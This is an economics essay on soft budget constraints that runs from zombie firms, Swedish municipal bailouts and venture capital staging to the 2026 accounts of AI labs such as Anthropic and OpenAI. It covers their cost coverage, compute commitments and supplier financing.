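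Delay also appears to hurt productivity, measured as output from a given amount of labour and capital. Productivity grew slowest in the industries where zombie firms increased most. The comparison covers only a couple of dozen industries, so a few can sway the result. Among manufacturers alone, the link weakens by more than half when electronic machinery and textiles are excluded.

Caballero and colleagues thought the same thing had happened in former socialist countries, where state firms kept alive by loans from state banks held back private ones. They mention the debate about China in the 2000s as the latest example but offer no measurements for it. They also mention American airlines, which could keep flying after going bankrupt, so lenient bankruptcy law may crowd a market much as lenient lending does.

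### Swedish municipalities and their neighbours

The Japanese studies measure the help that companies received. Kornai's definition requires that managers expected it. After ten years of forgiven loans they presumably did, but the researchers did not ask them. Research on Swedish municipalities comes closer to testing expectation. Municipalities are not firms and cannot close, but the central government rescued them so often that researchers could estimate how likely each one was to expect another rescue.

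Between 1979 and 1992 the Swedish government made 1,408 discretionary transfers to municipalities, meaning grants it decided case by case. Pettersson-Lidbom (2010), in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, estimates that a municipality moving from a hard budget constraint to a soft one increased its debt by more than 20% on average, or about 3.5% of total personal income. That estimate compares no chance of rescue with certain rescue. If the effect is proportional, a municipality that raised its estimate of its chance of rescue from 20% to 50% would have increased its debt by about 6%.

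An earlier working paper, *An Empirical Approach for Evaluating Soft Budget Constraints*, describes a way to estimate councils' expectations of a bailout, which nobody recorded. It covers 286 municipalities and 1,697 bailouts between 1974 and 1992, and assumes that councils formed sensible expectations from what they had seen. The method predicts each council's chance of a bailout from its own past bailouts and those of its neighbours, then checks whether debt rises with that predicted chance.

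A council's own bailout history is less convincing evidence that it expected rescue than its neighbours' bailouts are. A town with a shrinking population may need rescuing in 1980 and again in 1988, and borrow heavily in between, without ever expecting a bailout. Its neighbours' bailouts can show it that the government gives in easily, but they don't depend on how well the town runs its own affairs. Going from no chance of rescue to certainty raised debt by 6–10% when the chance was predicted from a council's own bailouts, and by roughly four times as much when it was predicted from its neighbours'.

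Neighbouring towns share economic shocks as well as information. If a steelworks closes, several towns around it may need help and borrow more at once, which could explain part of the larger estimate. The two estimates are also far enough apart that the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, this design addresses the objection about weakness most directly, and both versions find an effect in the same direction. It measures borrowing, which may have paid for useless projects or for good schools.

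A later Swedish rescue turned out differently. The government offered grants to 36 municipalities in financial trouble on condition that they first tried to improve their finances. Dietrichson and Ellegård (2015) followed their costs and surpluses for the next decade. They compared each municipality with a synthetic control, a mix of other municipalities whose earlier record best matched its own. The grants did not erode financial discipline and may have improved it.

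Municipalities willing to accept conditions may have been more ready to reform than others, and matching on past finances cannot fully remove that difference. But the result is what we would expect from Kornai's definition, because a council that can get money only by cutting its costs first still has a reason to cut them.

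## Does plentiful venture capital make firms less disciplined?

Venture investors attach conditions to their money, as the Swedish government did in its later rescue, but they do it before anything has gone wrong. Mainly, they pay only part of the money at first and the rest as the firm meets targets, called milestones. For example, Tern's investors could have paid $10 million in January instead of $30 million, another $10 million once ten clinics were using the software, and the last $10 million once those clinics had renewed their contracts.

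At a loss of $1.25 million a month, the first payment lasts eight months. If the software has clearly failed by then, the investors can stop funding it, having lost $10 million. If they estimate a 40% chance of reaching the first target, they expect to pay at most 10 + 0.4 × 20 = $18 million, compared with $30 million if they pay everything in January.

Investors can write all the instalments into one contract, or make the firm sell new shares for each one. If the firm has to sell new shares, founders who miss a target get a lower price, so they give up more of the firm for the same cash.

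Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms and found that investors checked most often on those in industries with few physical assets, heavy research spending and share prices well above the firms' accounting value. This makes sense because a failed software firm leaves few physical assets to sell, and while it is running, an outsider can hardly tell whether the founders are building the product or something that interests them more. He also found that investors gather information periodically and keep the option of dropping firms that are unlikely to go public.

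In the model in *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth, 2018), a firm that gets more of its money upfront, rather than in instalments, can finish its project more cheaply, for instance because it doesn't have to stop and start. But it also has more to misspend, and its investors lose the chance to see how the project goes before committing more money. The best schedule depends on how the savings compare with these drawbacks.

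Investors also take seats on the board, and their contracts often give them more votes if the firm misses its targets. With enough votes, they can make the most drastic intervention, replacing the founder. Kaplan and Strömberg (2004), in *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions*, studied 11 venture firms' analyses of 67 investments and found that investors with more control intervened more in management. Those investors may have asked for control because they expected trouble, so the link doesn't prove that control improves a firm.

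Plentiful money weakens these arrangements, since founders with several offers can refuse terms they dislike. Late-stage investment in venture-backed firms grew from $14.2 billion in 2002 to $80 billion in 2019, and over the same period founders became better able to keep control of their boards.

### Investors who do not stop

Frequent checks are useful only if investors act on what they learn. *Throwing good money after bad?* (Guler 2007) combined a qualitative study of how venture firms make decisions with data on American investments from 1989 to 2004. The more of a company's funding rounds a venture firm had joined, the less likely it was to stop funding that company, even though the expected returns fell from round to round.

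Even perfectly disciplined investors would close fewer companies in later rounds, because a company in its fifth round has already passed four checks. They would also expect to earn less, because the company is less risky by then. Guler argues that investors are also reluctant to close companies because partners find it awkward to drop a project a colleague has championed, and because co-investors and the pension funds and endowments that invest in a venture fund add pressure. All of these people may be acting rationally. Procedures meant to correct one partner's bias gave other partners something to bargain over.

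*An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007) provides evidence that is harder to dismiss. It covers American companies founded between 1989 and 1993, with outcomes up to 2004. Signs of progress, such as new patents, predicted how investors treated the companies that eventually succeeded, but not how they treated those that failed. If investors were responding to news, good or bad, we would expect some sign of it among the failures too, although patents may be a worse guide to companies in trouble.

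At least one venture investor agrees. In AVC's *MBA Mondays Reblog* (2015), a blog post about sunk costs, the investor admits that most of the follow-on investments the firm made to protect earlier money were marginal or bad. The firm now tries to judge each new investment only by what it will earn. The post adds that reputation matters in such a small industry. This may make it harder to refuse money, since a reputation for doing so can put off good founders as well as weak ones.

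### What managers do with a cushion

The evidence so far is about investors. The best-known argument that managers themselves become careless when they have plenty of cash comes from Michael Jensen, an American financial economist. In 1986 he defined free cash flow as the cash a firm has left after funding every project that earns more than the cost of capital. He argued that shareholders would be better off if managers paid this cash out, but that managers often prefer to keep it, because running a bigger firm brings more power and usually more pay, and because a firm with its own cash does not have to justify its plans to investors.

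Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. After the price rises of the 1970s, oil companies kept spending heavily on exploration that earned less than its cost, and bought retailing and manufacturing businesses that they did not know how to run. Jensen's remedy was debt, because managers who miss interest payments can lose control of the firm.

Tern has no free cash flow in Jensen's sense, because its revenue does not cover its costs. It resembles the oil companies only for some months after a funding round, when its managers may hold more money than they can use well. This period lasts longer after a larger round, so Jensen's argument also supports having investors provide the money in instalments.

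Hvide and Møen (2009), in *Lean and Hungry or Fat and Content?*, tested how founders' personal wealth affects the profitability of small firms. They followed about 1,500 Norwegian men who founded companies between 1994 and 2002 and owned more than half the shares. Because Norway taxes wealth, tax records showed how rich each founder had been beforehand. Profit as a share of assets rose by about 8 percentage points between the founder at the 10th percentile of wealth and the one at the 75th, then fell by about 11 points between the 75th percentile and the richest founder. These figures control for age, education, earlier wages, industry and the state of the economy.

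The rise suggests that many founders had too little money to start at a sensible size. The fall is odd under a standard model. Suppose a firm's profit is θk^α − rk, where k is its assets, θ is the founder's ability, r is the cost of funds, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra assets become less useful. A founder with enough money adds assets until the last unit earns only its cost, which happens when αθk^(α−1) = r. Profit per unit of assets is then r/α − r, however able or rich the founder is. If r is 5% and α is 0.5, it is 5%.

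Hvide and Møen found that the fall in profitability came from founders who already had enough money, for whom more wealth should make no difference. They offer two explanations, which the data cannot separate. Rich founders may be less alert, or they may run a firm partly for independence and status and accept lower profits in return. A founder who makes that trade with his own money is not being undisciplined. These founders also had nobody who could refuse them the next instalment of funding, so the study is better evidence about personal wealth than about venture capital.

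Studies of larger numbers of firms are more favorable to slack. *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (2004) pools 66 earlier studies and reports that firms with more slack did better financially. In *Slack resources, firm performance, and the institutional context*, Vanacker, Collewaert and Zahra (2017) found that among 162,633 private firms in 26 European countries, spare cash was associated with better performance, with diminishing returns, while spare staff was associated with worse performance. George's *Slack Resources and the Performance of Privately Held Firms* (2005), which covers 900 firms, also reports that the effect depends on the form of slack. Bradley (2010), in *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments*, notes that the conflicting results are easier to reconcile once researchers allow for a benefit that rises and then falls as slack increases.

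Reverse causation affects all of these studies. Profitable firms accumulate cash, so some of the apparent benefit of slack must be the effect of good performance on slack. Departments inside a large company are a slightly cleaner case, because head office gives them their budgets much as investors fund a start-up. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, surveyed 264 departments of two multinationals and found the most innovation at intermediate levels of slack. Departments with too little slack avoided any experiment whose success was uncertain. Nohria and Gulati (1997) wrote that too much slack made departments complacent and their controls lax. The finding rests on survey answers from two companies, so it doesn't show how much slack is too much for other organizations.

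### Booms bring more failures and bigger successes

If abundant money made venture investors careless, start-ups first funded in a boom should do worse across the board. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, tested this on 12,285 American start-ups that first raised money between 1985 and 2004, and followed them through 2010. They split the quarters of each period into an active half and a quiet half by the number of start-ups funded.

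| | First funded in an active quarter | First funded in a quiet quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised in first round | $5.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Listed on a stock exchange | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents from first three years (listed firms) | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent (listed firms) | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The start-ups funded in active quarters failed much more often than those funded in quiet ones and were a little less likely to list, but those that listed were worth nearly twice as much. Multiplying the chance of listing by the average value of the firms that listed gives $37.6 million per start-up funded in an active quarter and $26 million per start-up funded in a quiet one. These figures leave out acquisitions, and the start-ups funded in active quarters had also used more of their investors' money.

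Firms that start in a boom might also list in a boom, when share prices are generally high. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore compared firms that listed in the same year and controlled for the level of the stock market on the day of listing. A firm that started in a busy quarter for venture investment (the 75th percentile) was still worth about $54 million more at listing than one that started in a slow quarter (the 25th). Leaving out the internet bubble years of 1998–2000 cuts the effect on failure by more than half but hardly changes the effect on value.

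Startups funded in booms have both more failures and bigger successes, partly because good investors find better opportunities while foolish ones rush in beside them. But the same investors also changed what they funded. The bigger successes came from experienced investors, those with at least five investments in the previous two years. Less experienced investors also had more failures in booms, but without clearly larger successes to make up for them.

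Booms may also happen because risky new technologies have just appeared, in which case the risk would attract the money. To separate the two explanations, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the sums that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies and have little interest in new technology, but pension funds and endowments tend to increase their allocations to buyouts and venture capital together. When venture investment rose for this reason, start-ups' outcomes became even more spread out. The method assumes that buyout fundraising is unrelated to how risky new ideas will be two years later, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

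These results are hard to reconcile with a soft budget constraint, which would keep firms open, because the firms funded during the boom closed more often. Still, their investors may not have chosen to stop funding them. A start-up that raised money in 1999 needed more in 2001, when little was available, and a market-wide halt in funding can close a firm that its own investors would have kept funding.

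Booms also weakened the safeguard that Dewatripont and Maskin saw in dividing a project among several investors. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that first rounds of a given size had fewer investors in busy periods. They think investors worried less in those periods about finding money for later rounds, and so had less need for partners to share the financing.

### What Uber did with $24 billion

Uber, the American ride-hailing company, raised about $24 billion from private investors before it listed its shares in May 2019. It owned few cars and little property, and its payroll was modest. Much of the money went to low fares and free trips for riders and bonuses for drivers. Its operating loss was $644 million in 2014, $1.3 billion in 2015, about $3 billion in 2016, $4.1 billion in 2017 and about $3 billion in 2018, or about $12 billion over the five years. Uber also spent over $2.5 billion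 in total trying to develop self-driving cars, which would have removed the cost of drivers.

Wansley and Weinstein (2023), in *Venture Predation*, argue that Uber's low fares were predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive out competitors and then raising prices. Courts and many economists used to think this irrational, since the firm loses money on every sale and new competitors can appear when it raises prices. Wansley and Weinstein reply that venture investors can profit by selling their shares to someone who expects the price increases to work, whether or not they do. Benchmark, a venture firm, put $9 million into Uber in 2011 and made about $5.8 billion, although Uber had yet to make an operating profit when it went public.

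Some of the subsidy has an innocent explanation. Riders will not use an app with no drivers, and drivers won't join one with no riders, so somebody has to pay to get both started. Wansley and Weinstein accept this, but say that Uber kept subsidising rides well after it had enough of both. Riders and drivers could also switch easily to Lyft, its main competitor, so low fares did not tie them to Uber. I find their argument persuasive on why fares were low, but less so on whether the plan worked. Lyft had venture money too, and Uber's share of the American market fell from over 90% in early 2015 to roughly three quarters by 2023.

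Uber found it harder to raise money once it had to publish its accounts. In 2018 banks had suggested that it might be worth $120 billion on listing, but it ended its first day of trading worth $69.7 billion, below its last private valuation. Shareholders wanted profits, which Uber could not make at its old prices. Between January 2018 and July 2021 the price of a ride with Uber or Lyft rose by 92%, partly because of a shortage of drivers.

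Uber cut long-term research early. In May 2020, with the pandemic keeping riders at home, it cut thousands of jobs and closed its AI research lab, and that December it handed its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora. Money was not the only reason for giving up the unit, since one of its test cars had killed a pedestrian in 2018. The ride business, which had paying customers, continued and brought Uber its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2023. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*, published in March 2026, compares AI labs to Uber and predicts that their prices will rise in the same way.

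Uber's managers were free to lose money, but that alone did not give them a soft budget. Investors had agreed to the losses as part of a plan, and would probably have left if Uber had stopped growing. The managers were under pressure to gain customers, but much less pressure to keep costs down.

WeWork, which rents office space and lets it out by the desk, had a softer budget. It raised over $12 billion and lost about $3 billion between 2016 and 2018. It underpriced its competitors and spent money on a sauna, a private jet and several unrelated businesses. According to Wansley and Weinstein, the Benchmark partner on its board admitted to being unsure how it would become profitable, and expected the founder, Adam Neumann, to work it out. WeWork filed to list its shares in August 2019, but had to abandon the listing after outsiders saw its accounts. Neumann stepped down as chief executive within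 six weeks of the filing.

By then Neumann had taken about $700 million out of the company through share sales and loans, so the threat of closure can hardly have worried him. Founders now often sell some of their shares long before a listing, which makes them less afraid of failing and more willing to take the risks their investors want.

### Soft money and bold money

Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of ten research firms, and each needs another $3 million to finish. After the first stage, three have promising results. One of those three will return $30 million, and the other nine firms will return nothing. An investor who stops funding the seven disappointing firms spends 10 + 9 = $19 million and gains $11 million. One who finishes all ten spends $40 million and loses $10 million. Both investors took the same risks at the start and had nine firms fail, so the difference comes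 entirely from the $21 million the second investor spent on the seven firms after their disappointing results.

But early results are often a poor guide. If one of the seven disappointing firms would also have returned $30 million, finishing all ten brings in $60 million for $40 million, and an investor who does so earns more than one who stops funding the seven. Parry uses a model of venture funding to argue that tight money in later rounds hurts good projects. In simulations, moving 5% of British venture funding from early to late rounds, without increasing the total, raises the number of firms that go public by 15%.

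An investor who keeps funding a firm may be bold or soft, depending on whether any result would have made it stop and whether the founders knew that. A bold investor funds an experiment that can fail and stops if it does. If the investor is soft, the founders can expect more money whatever the experiment finds, so they have less reason to design a good one or report the result honestly.

An investor's record helps outsiders judge whether it will enforce its targets. If it has made fifty investments over ten years and withheld payments from several companies that missed their targets, the founders it backs have reason to take the targets seriously. If it has never withheld a payment, it has either chosen its companies remarkably well or keeps funding those that miss their targets. A backer with most of its money in one company has no such record, so outsiders have little to go on except the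 terms of the deal and how much the backer would lose by enforcing them.

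## Who pays for the AI labs' spending in 2026?

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders could only estimate how much of the largest AI labs' spending their customers paid for. Then Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts before selling shares to the public, and The Wall Street Journal reported the results that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had given its investors. Unlike Google, Meta and SpaceX, both are stand-alone labs, meaning that AI is their only business.

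### How much customers cover

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 50% more than in the second, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $20.9 billion, and revenue from customers covered 48% of that. The share of costs covered by revenue is 1 ÷ (1 − m), where m is the operating margin, or profit as a percentage of revenue. OpenAI's margin went from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third, so the share rose from 40% to 48%, even though the loss grew by $0.8 billion.

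The adjusted loss excludes pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion in the quarter according to Kommersant's *WSJ*, a summary of the Journal's reporting. This pay uses no cash, but shareholders bear the cost because each new share reduces their stake. Including it raises OpenAI's costs to $23.5 billion and lowers its coverage to 43%.

Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was $16.96 billion and its operating loss was $567 million, so revenue covered 97% of operating costs. In 2025, its revenue of $4.59 billion covered 36% of its $12.65 billion in operating costs, about the same share as Tern's. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was 109% of operating costs.

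Anthropic's loss includes share-based pay, so comparing it with OpenAI's adjusted figure makes OpenAI look better by comparison. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted result, which the research firm Sacra says excludes share-based pay and non-cash gifts to charity. On that basis, it made a $2.5 billion profit in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). A charge for matching donations accounts for about $2 billion of the difference between the two results.

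| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Costs | Sales coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, without pay in shares | $10.0bn | −$10.9bn | $20.9bn | 48% |
| Anthropic, without pay in shares or donations | $17.0bn | +$2.5bn | $14.5bn | 117% |
| OpenAI, with pay in shares | $10.0bn | −$13.5bn | $23.5bn | 43% |
| Anthropic, all operating costs | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | $17.5bn | 97% |

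On either basis, Anthropic's customers cover more than twice as large a share of its costs as OpenAI's do. The comparison is still imperfect because OpenAI may leave out other items known to its investors but not to the public.

When businesses buy Claude through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company keeps a fee, which Anthropic counts in both its revenue and its costs. These fees rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Subtracting $2.7 billion from both revenue and costs would lower coverage for the first half of 2026 only from 96% to 95%. Counting the fees this way affects revenue comparisons more than coverage, at least when a lab is close to breaking even.

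### Who pays for the research

A lab's revenue could cover the cost of serving its customers and still leave investors to pay for everything else. According to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic had about 2% of its $1.16 billion revenue, or some $23 million, left in the first half of 2025 after running Claude for customers and paying for partners and marketing. Computing for training, research and internal use cost at least $1.2 billion, so investors were paying for practically all of the research.

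A year later, the same calculation left about 66% of $16.29 billion, or $10.7 billion, to cover at least $5.9 billion of computing for research and internal use. Customers were now paying for that computing and for much of the research staff. The split between uses is an estimate, because Anthropic runs its computers as one pool and does not publish how it divides them.

Labs can also lose revenue from customers. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its largest clients had no long-term contract, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The customer base has since broadened, though the five largest still brought in about 25% of revenue in 2026. One of the largest, Meta, has been trying to use Claude less as it develops its own models, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises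 record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

### Why Anthropic reported an $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, over a hundred times its operating loss of $693 million. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares.

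Suppose an investor lends $10 million to an AI lab called Tern on a note that converts into a tenth of its shares, at a time when Tern is worth $100 million. If Tern's valuation rises to $300 million, the note is worth $30 million. Tern must then report a $20 million loss, because what it owes the investor is worth that much more than before. It has paid out no cash, and it reports the loss only because its valuation rose.

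Anthropic's charge for changes of this kind was $72.4 billion in the half-year, up from $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. It grew as investors put a higher value on the company. These charges account for $113.2 billion of the $132.9 billion in losses Anthropic had accumulated by the end of June. They represent a real transfer from the existing owners, who will hold a smaller share once the notes convert. But they don't measure how long the money will last, and if Anthropic's valuation fell, it would record a gain under the same rule.

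Another $7.7 billion of the half-year's net loss came from neither operations nor this revaluation. The operating result is therefore a better measure than the net loss of whether customers cover the lab's costs. If they don't, the cash balance is a better guide to how long the lab could keep operating.

### A very large cushion

By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion, of which $112.4 billion was cash and the rest short-term investments, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). The difference is only $9.4 billion, partly because Anthropic had closed its latest private round in May and had hardly begun to spend it. The business had also stopped using up cash, with cash flow of plus $3.9 billion for the half-year, according to the blog thezvi's reading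 of the prospectus. That is compatible with an operating loss because some costs, including pay in shares, take no cash.

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, and early reports put the sale at $81.3 billion. The underwriters fully exercised their option to buy 147 million more shares at the same price. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) puts the final total at $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and selling shareholders received about $1.9 billion. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, so Anthropic took in $117.6 billion before fees, compared with $141.1 billion in all its previous years.

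Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO* estimates that the IPO increased Anthropic's cash and short-term investments from $131.8 billion to $237.2 billion. That estimate predates the banks' extra shares, which bring the total to about $249 billion. At its third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic could cover all its costs for three and a half years with no revenue.

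OpenAI has less financial room because payments from its customers cover less than half of its costs. Early in November it raised $11 billion, about as much as its adjusted operating loss for one quarter.

### Promises to buy computing

Some of Anthropic's cash may not count as slack, because the company has signed contracts for far more computing than it uses today. Many of these contracts are take-or-pay. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it agreed to, for instance, it must pay the difference.

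Published totals for these promises range from about $320 billion to more than $900 billion because they count different things at different dates.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About $320bn | The table of contractual obligations in the November filing, nearly all of it purchase commitments |
| $518bn | Expected spending with six partners over a decade, in a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September |
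| About $637bn | The named contracts in the public filing of 26 October, added up |
| About $800bn | Estimates by Tom's Hardware and thezvi from the same filing |
| $895.4bn | All purchase and lease commitments for computing and infrastructure, in the November filing |
| $900.9bn | The same measure, as reported on the day the shares began trading |

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* lists wholly or largely binding commitments of $161.2 billion for equipment leases related to the chip company Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. Together these make up 80% of the $518 billion. The rest is up to $84.5 billion for xAI, now part of SpaceX, and about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. Anthropic can largely cancel the xAI agreement at 90 days' notice, so that part is closer to an option than a debt. The contracts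 run for up to ten years, so The Korea Times is mistaken in describing the whole sum as spending for the coming year.

Leases account for much of the gap between $320 billion and $895.4 billion. A company does not normally put a lease on its balance sheet until it can use the equipment, and most of Anthropic's chips have not arrived. Its signed leases that had not yet begun grew from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion in June 2026. Even the largest total leaves out the $150 billion to $175 billion in likely payments that the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes under agreements that fix no dollar amount.

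The timing of the payments is more informative than their total. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $40 billion. It expects to incur about $447.5 billion of the $895.4 billion before December 2030, an average of about $105 billion a year.

Computing cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter. If that share held, $105 billion of computing would require about $180 billion in annual revenue, more than double Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion at the end of October. That is well within reach for a company whose revenue grew thirteenfold in a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) also concludes that revenue must rise to hundreds of billions a year, and that Anthropic could struggle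 if demand for its coding tools is close to its limit.

If revenue stalled instead, Anthropic could not shrink its costs to match, because it would still owe most of the money. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that being wrong by a single year about the rate of growth could bankrupt it. Its cushion of about $249 billion reduces that risk. The cushion would cover all the commitments due in the next year three and a half times over, but it would last less than two and a half years at the later average of $105 billion a year.

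Buying less computing in advance can also be expensive. About $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter computing came from short-term contracts, which the company says were significantly more expensive than multi-year ones and were the main reason it returned to an operating loss. Multi-year contracts raise coverage in a good year, but a lab must keep paying for them if sales fall, when it could drop short-term capacity.

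### Labs with few customers

Other stand-alone labs are much further from covering their costs with sales. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025. It said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Thinking Machines, started by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025, months before it had a product to sell. Labs without sales rely entirely on investors' money and have no revenue to fall back on if a funding round fails.

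Two Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish audited accounts. In 2024, Zhipu had revenue of about 312 million yuan and an adjusted net loss of about 2.5 billion yuan. MiniMax had revenue of about $30 million and an adjusted net loss of about $244 million. If we treat those losses as the costs that customers didn't pay, customers covered about 11% of costs at both companies. MiniMax's unadjusted loss was nearly twice as large, mostly because of the same kind of revaluation that inflated Anthropic's loss.

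A lab can list on a stock exchange while its customers still pay less than it spends. The listing then gives it a larger group of investors to cover the shortfall.

The French lab Mistral sells its models to businesses. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for chip factories. The companies also agreed to explore using Mistral's models in ASML's products and operations, so ASML could become a customer as well as a shareholder.

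### When suppliers invest in their customers

Much of the money behind the largest labs comes from companies that sell to them. If a cloud company buys $5 billion of a lab's new shares and the lab spends the money renting that company's computers, the cloud company gets its cash back, minus the cost of running the machines. It also holds the shares and reports $5 billion of sales. Critics call arrangements like this circular finance.

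Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reports that in November 2025 Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, partly on Nvidia's chips, while Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. All seven buyers in Anthropic's private placement of November 2026 also make chips or sell computing. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, AMD took $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron took $1 billion each, and an arm of TSMC took $500 million. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that Google's and AMD's purchases counted towards investments they had already promised, so not all of the $26 billion was new support.

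In the simple case, a cloud company invests $5 billion in a lab and the lab pays it $5 billion in rent. The lab's coverage, the share of its costs paid from revenue, stays accurate because the investment counts as outside capital, not revenue, and the rent counts as a cost. But the cloud company's sales figures are misleading, because some of those sales would not exist without its investment.

A lab's coverage, the share of its costs paid for by sales, becomes unreliable when a backer is also a customer. Suppose a lab has costs of 100 and outside customers who pay 50. If a backer buys 30 worth of shares, coverage stays at 50%. If the backer instead buys 30 worth of AI services that it doesn't need, coverage rises to 80%, although the lab depends on the backer just as much. Anthropic's filing describes the cloud companies as both investors and customers, but a reader cannot tell from it how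 much they would buy if they owned no shares.

Sales through the cloud companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Most of that money presumably came from other businesses that wanted Claude, not from the cloud companies themselves. But these companies, which also back Anthropic, control the sales channel, can see Anthropic's prices, and sell models of their own.

A backer can also support a lab by lowering its reported costs. In one arrangement, banks and investors lend money to a new company that buys Broadcom's chips and rents them to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) describes a $63 billion deal of this kind. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. If $10 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $3 billion,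 Broadcom would pay $4.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. Lenders who carry less risk can charge less interest, which should lower the rent. The guarantee is worth money to Anthropic but doesn't appear in its revenue or capital.

Broadcom has also agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes to cover lease payments on its equipment. When Anthropic uses the notes, it still counts the rent as a cost, but Broadcom is lending it the money to pay.

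Supplier financing is not unusual in itself. Manufacturers have long lent to customers who couldn't pay at once, and a supplier that knows the market may judge the risk better than a bank. One analyst, Gil Luria, thinks Broadcom has to offer such guarantees to compete with Nvidia, which supports some of its own large buyers. The suppliers' investments also couldn't pay for everything Anthropic has promised to buy. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add $15 billion, while Anthropic has committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon. Google has invested $23 billion and may add $20 billion, compared with a commitment of $114.5 billion. Even if both companies invested the full amounts, Amazon would have funded 30% of Anthropic's purchases from it and Google 38%. Customers or other investors must pay for the rest.

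The suppliers also rely on outside money. Anthropic warned in its filing that its computing providers need loans and guarantees from others to buy chips, and that capacity might arrive late or cost more if they lost that support. A fall in investors' enthusiasm for AI could therefore make a lab's own shares harder to sell and leave its suppliers with less to invest in it. The sale in November gave Anthropic some protection against both, and the company says the money could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and lenders. OpenAI is more exposed because it has yet to list and still needs about $11 billion a quarter beyond what its customers pay.

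## Can the AI labs' backers credibly refuse more money?

OpenAI's dependence on outside money makes its budget soft only if backers would pay after disappointing results and its managers, expecting this, take less care. Anderson and colleagues asked managers in Mongolia what they expected, but nobody has asked the labs' managers, so outsiders have to judge from payments, contracts and the occasional refusal.

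### Amazon pays early

Amazon's payment to OpenAI looks the most like a rescue. While the terms were still being negotiated, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (February 2026) cited a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion immediately and another $35 billion if OpenAI went public or reached a milestone in artificial general intelligence (AGI, or human-level AI). By the end of July, Amazon had paid the full $50 billion, although OpenAI had neither gone public nor announced AGI.

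Amazon disclosed in a filing on 31 July that it had invested $15 billion in OpenAI in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). It gave no reason for the last two payments. LiFO's *Amazon*, a Greek summary of the Financial Times's reporting, dates the final payment to the last week of July and treats both conditions as unmet.

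If Amazon bought shares before its conditions were met, the contract suggests that it was not dropping those conditions as a soft backer would. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), its subsidiary could buy any or all of the shares at any time "in its sole discretion". A listing in the United States, or certain milestones, would have obliged it to buy whatever was left. So the conditions limited Amazon's freedom to withhold money, and they did not have to be met before it could invest.

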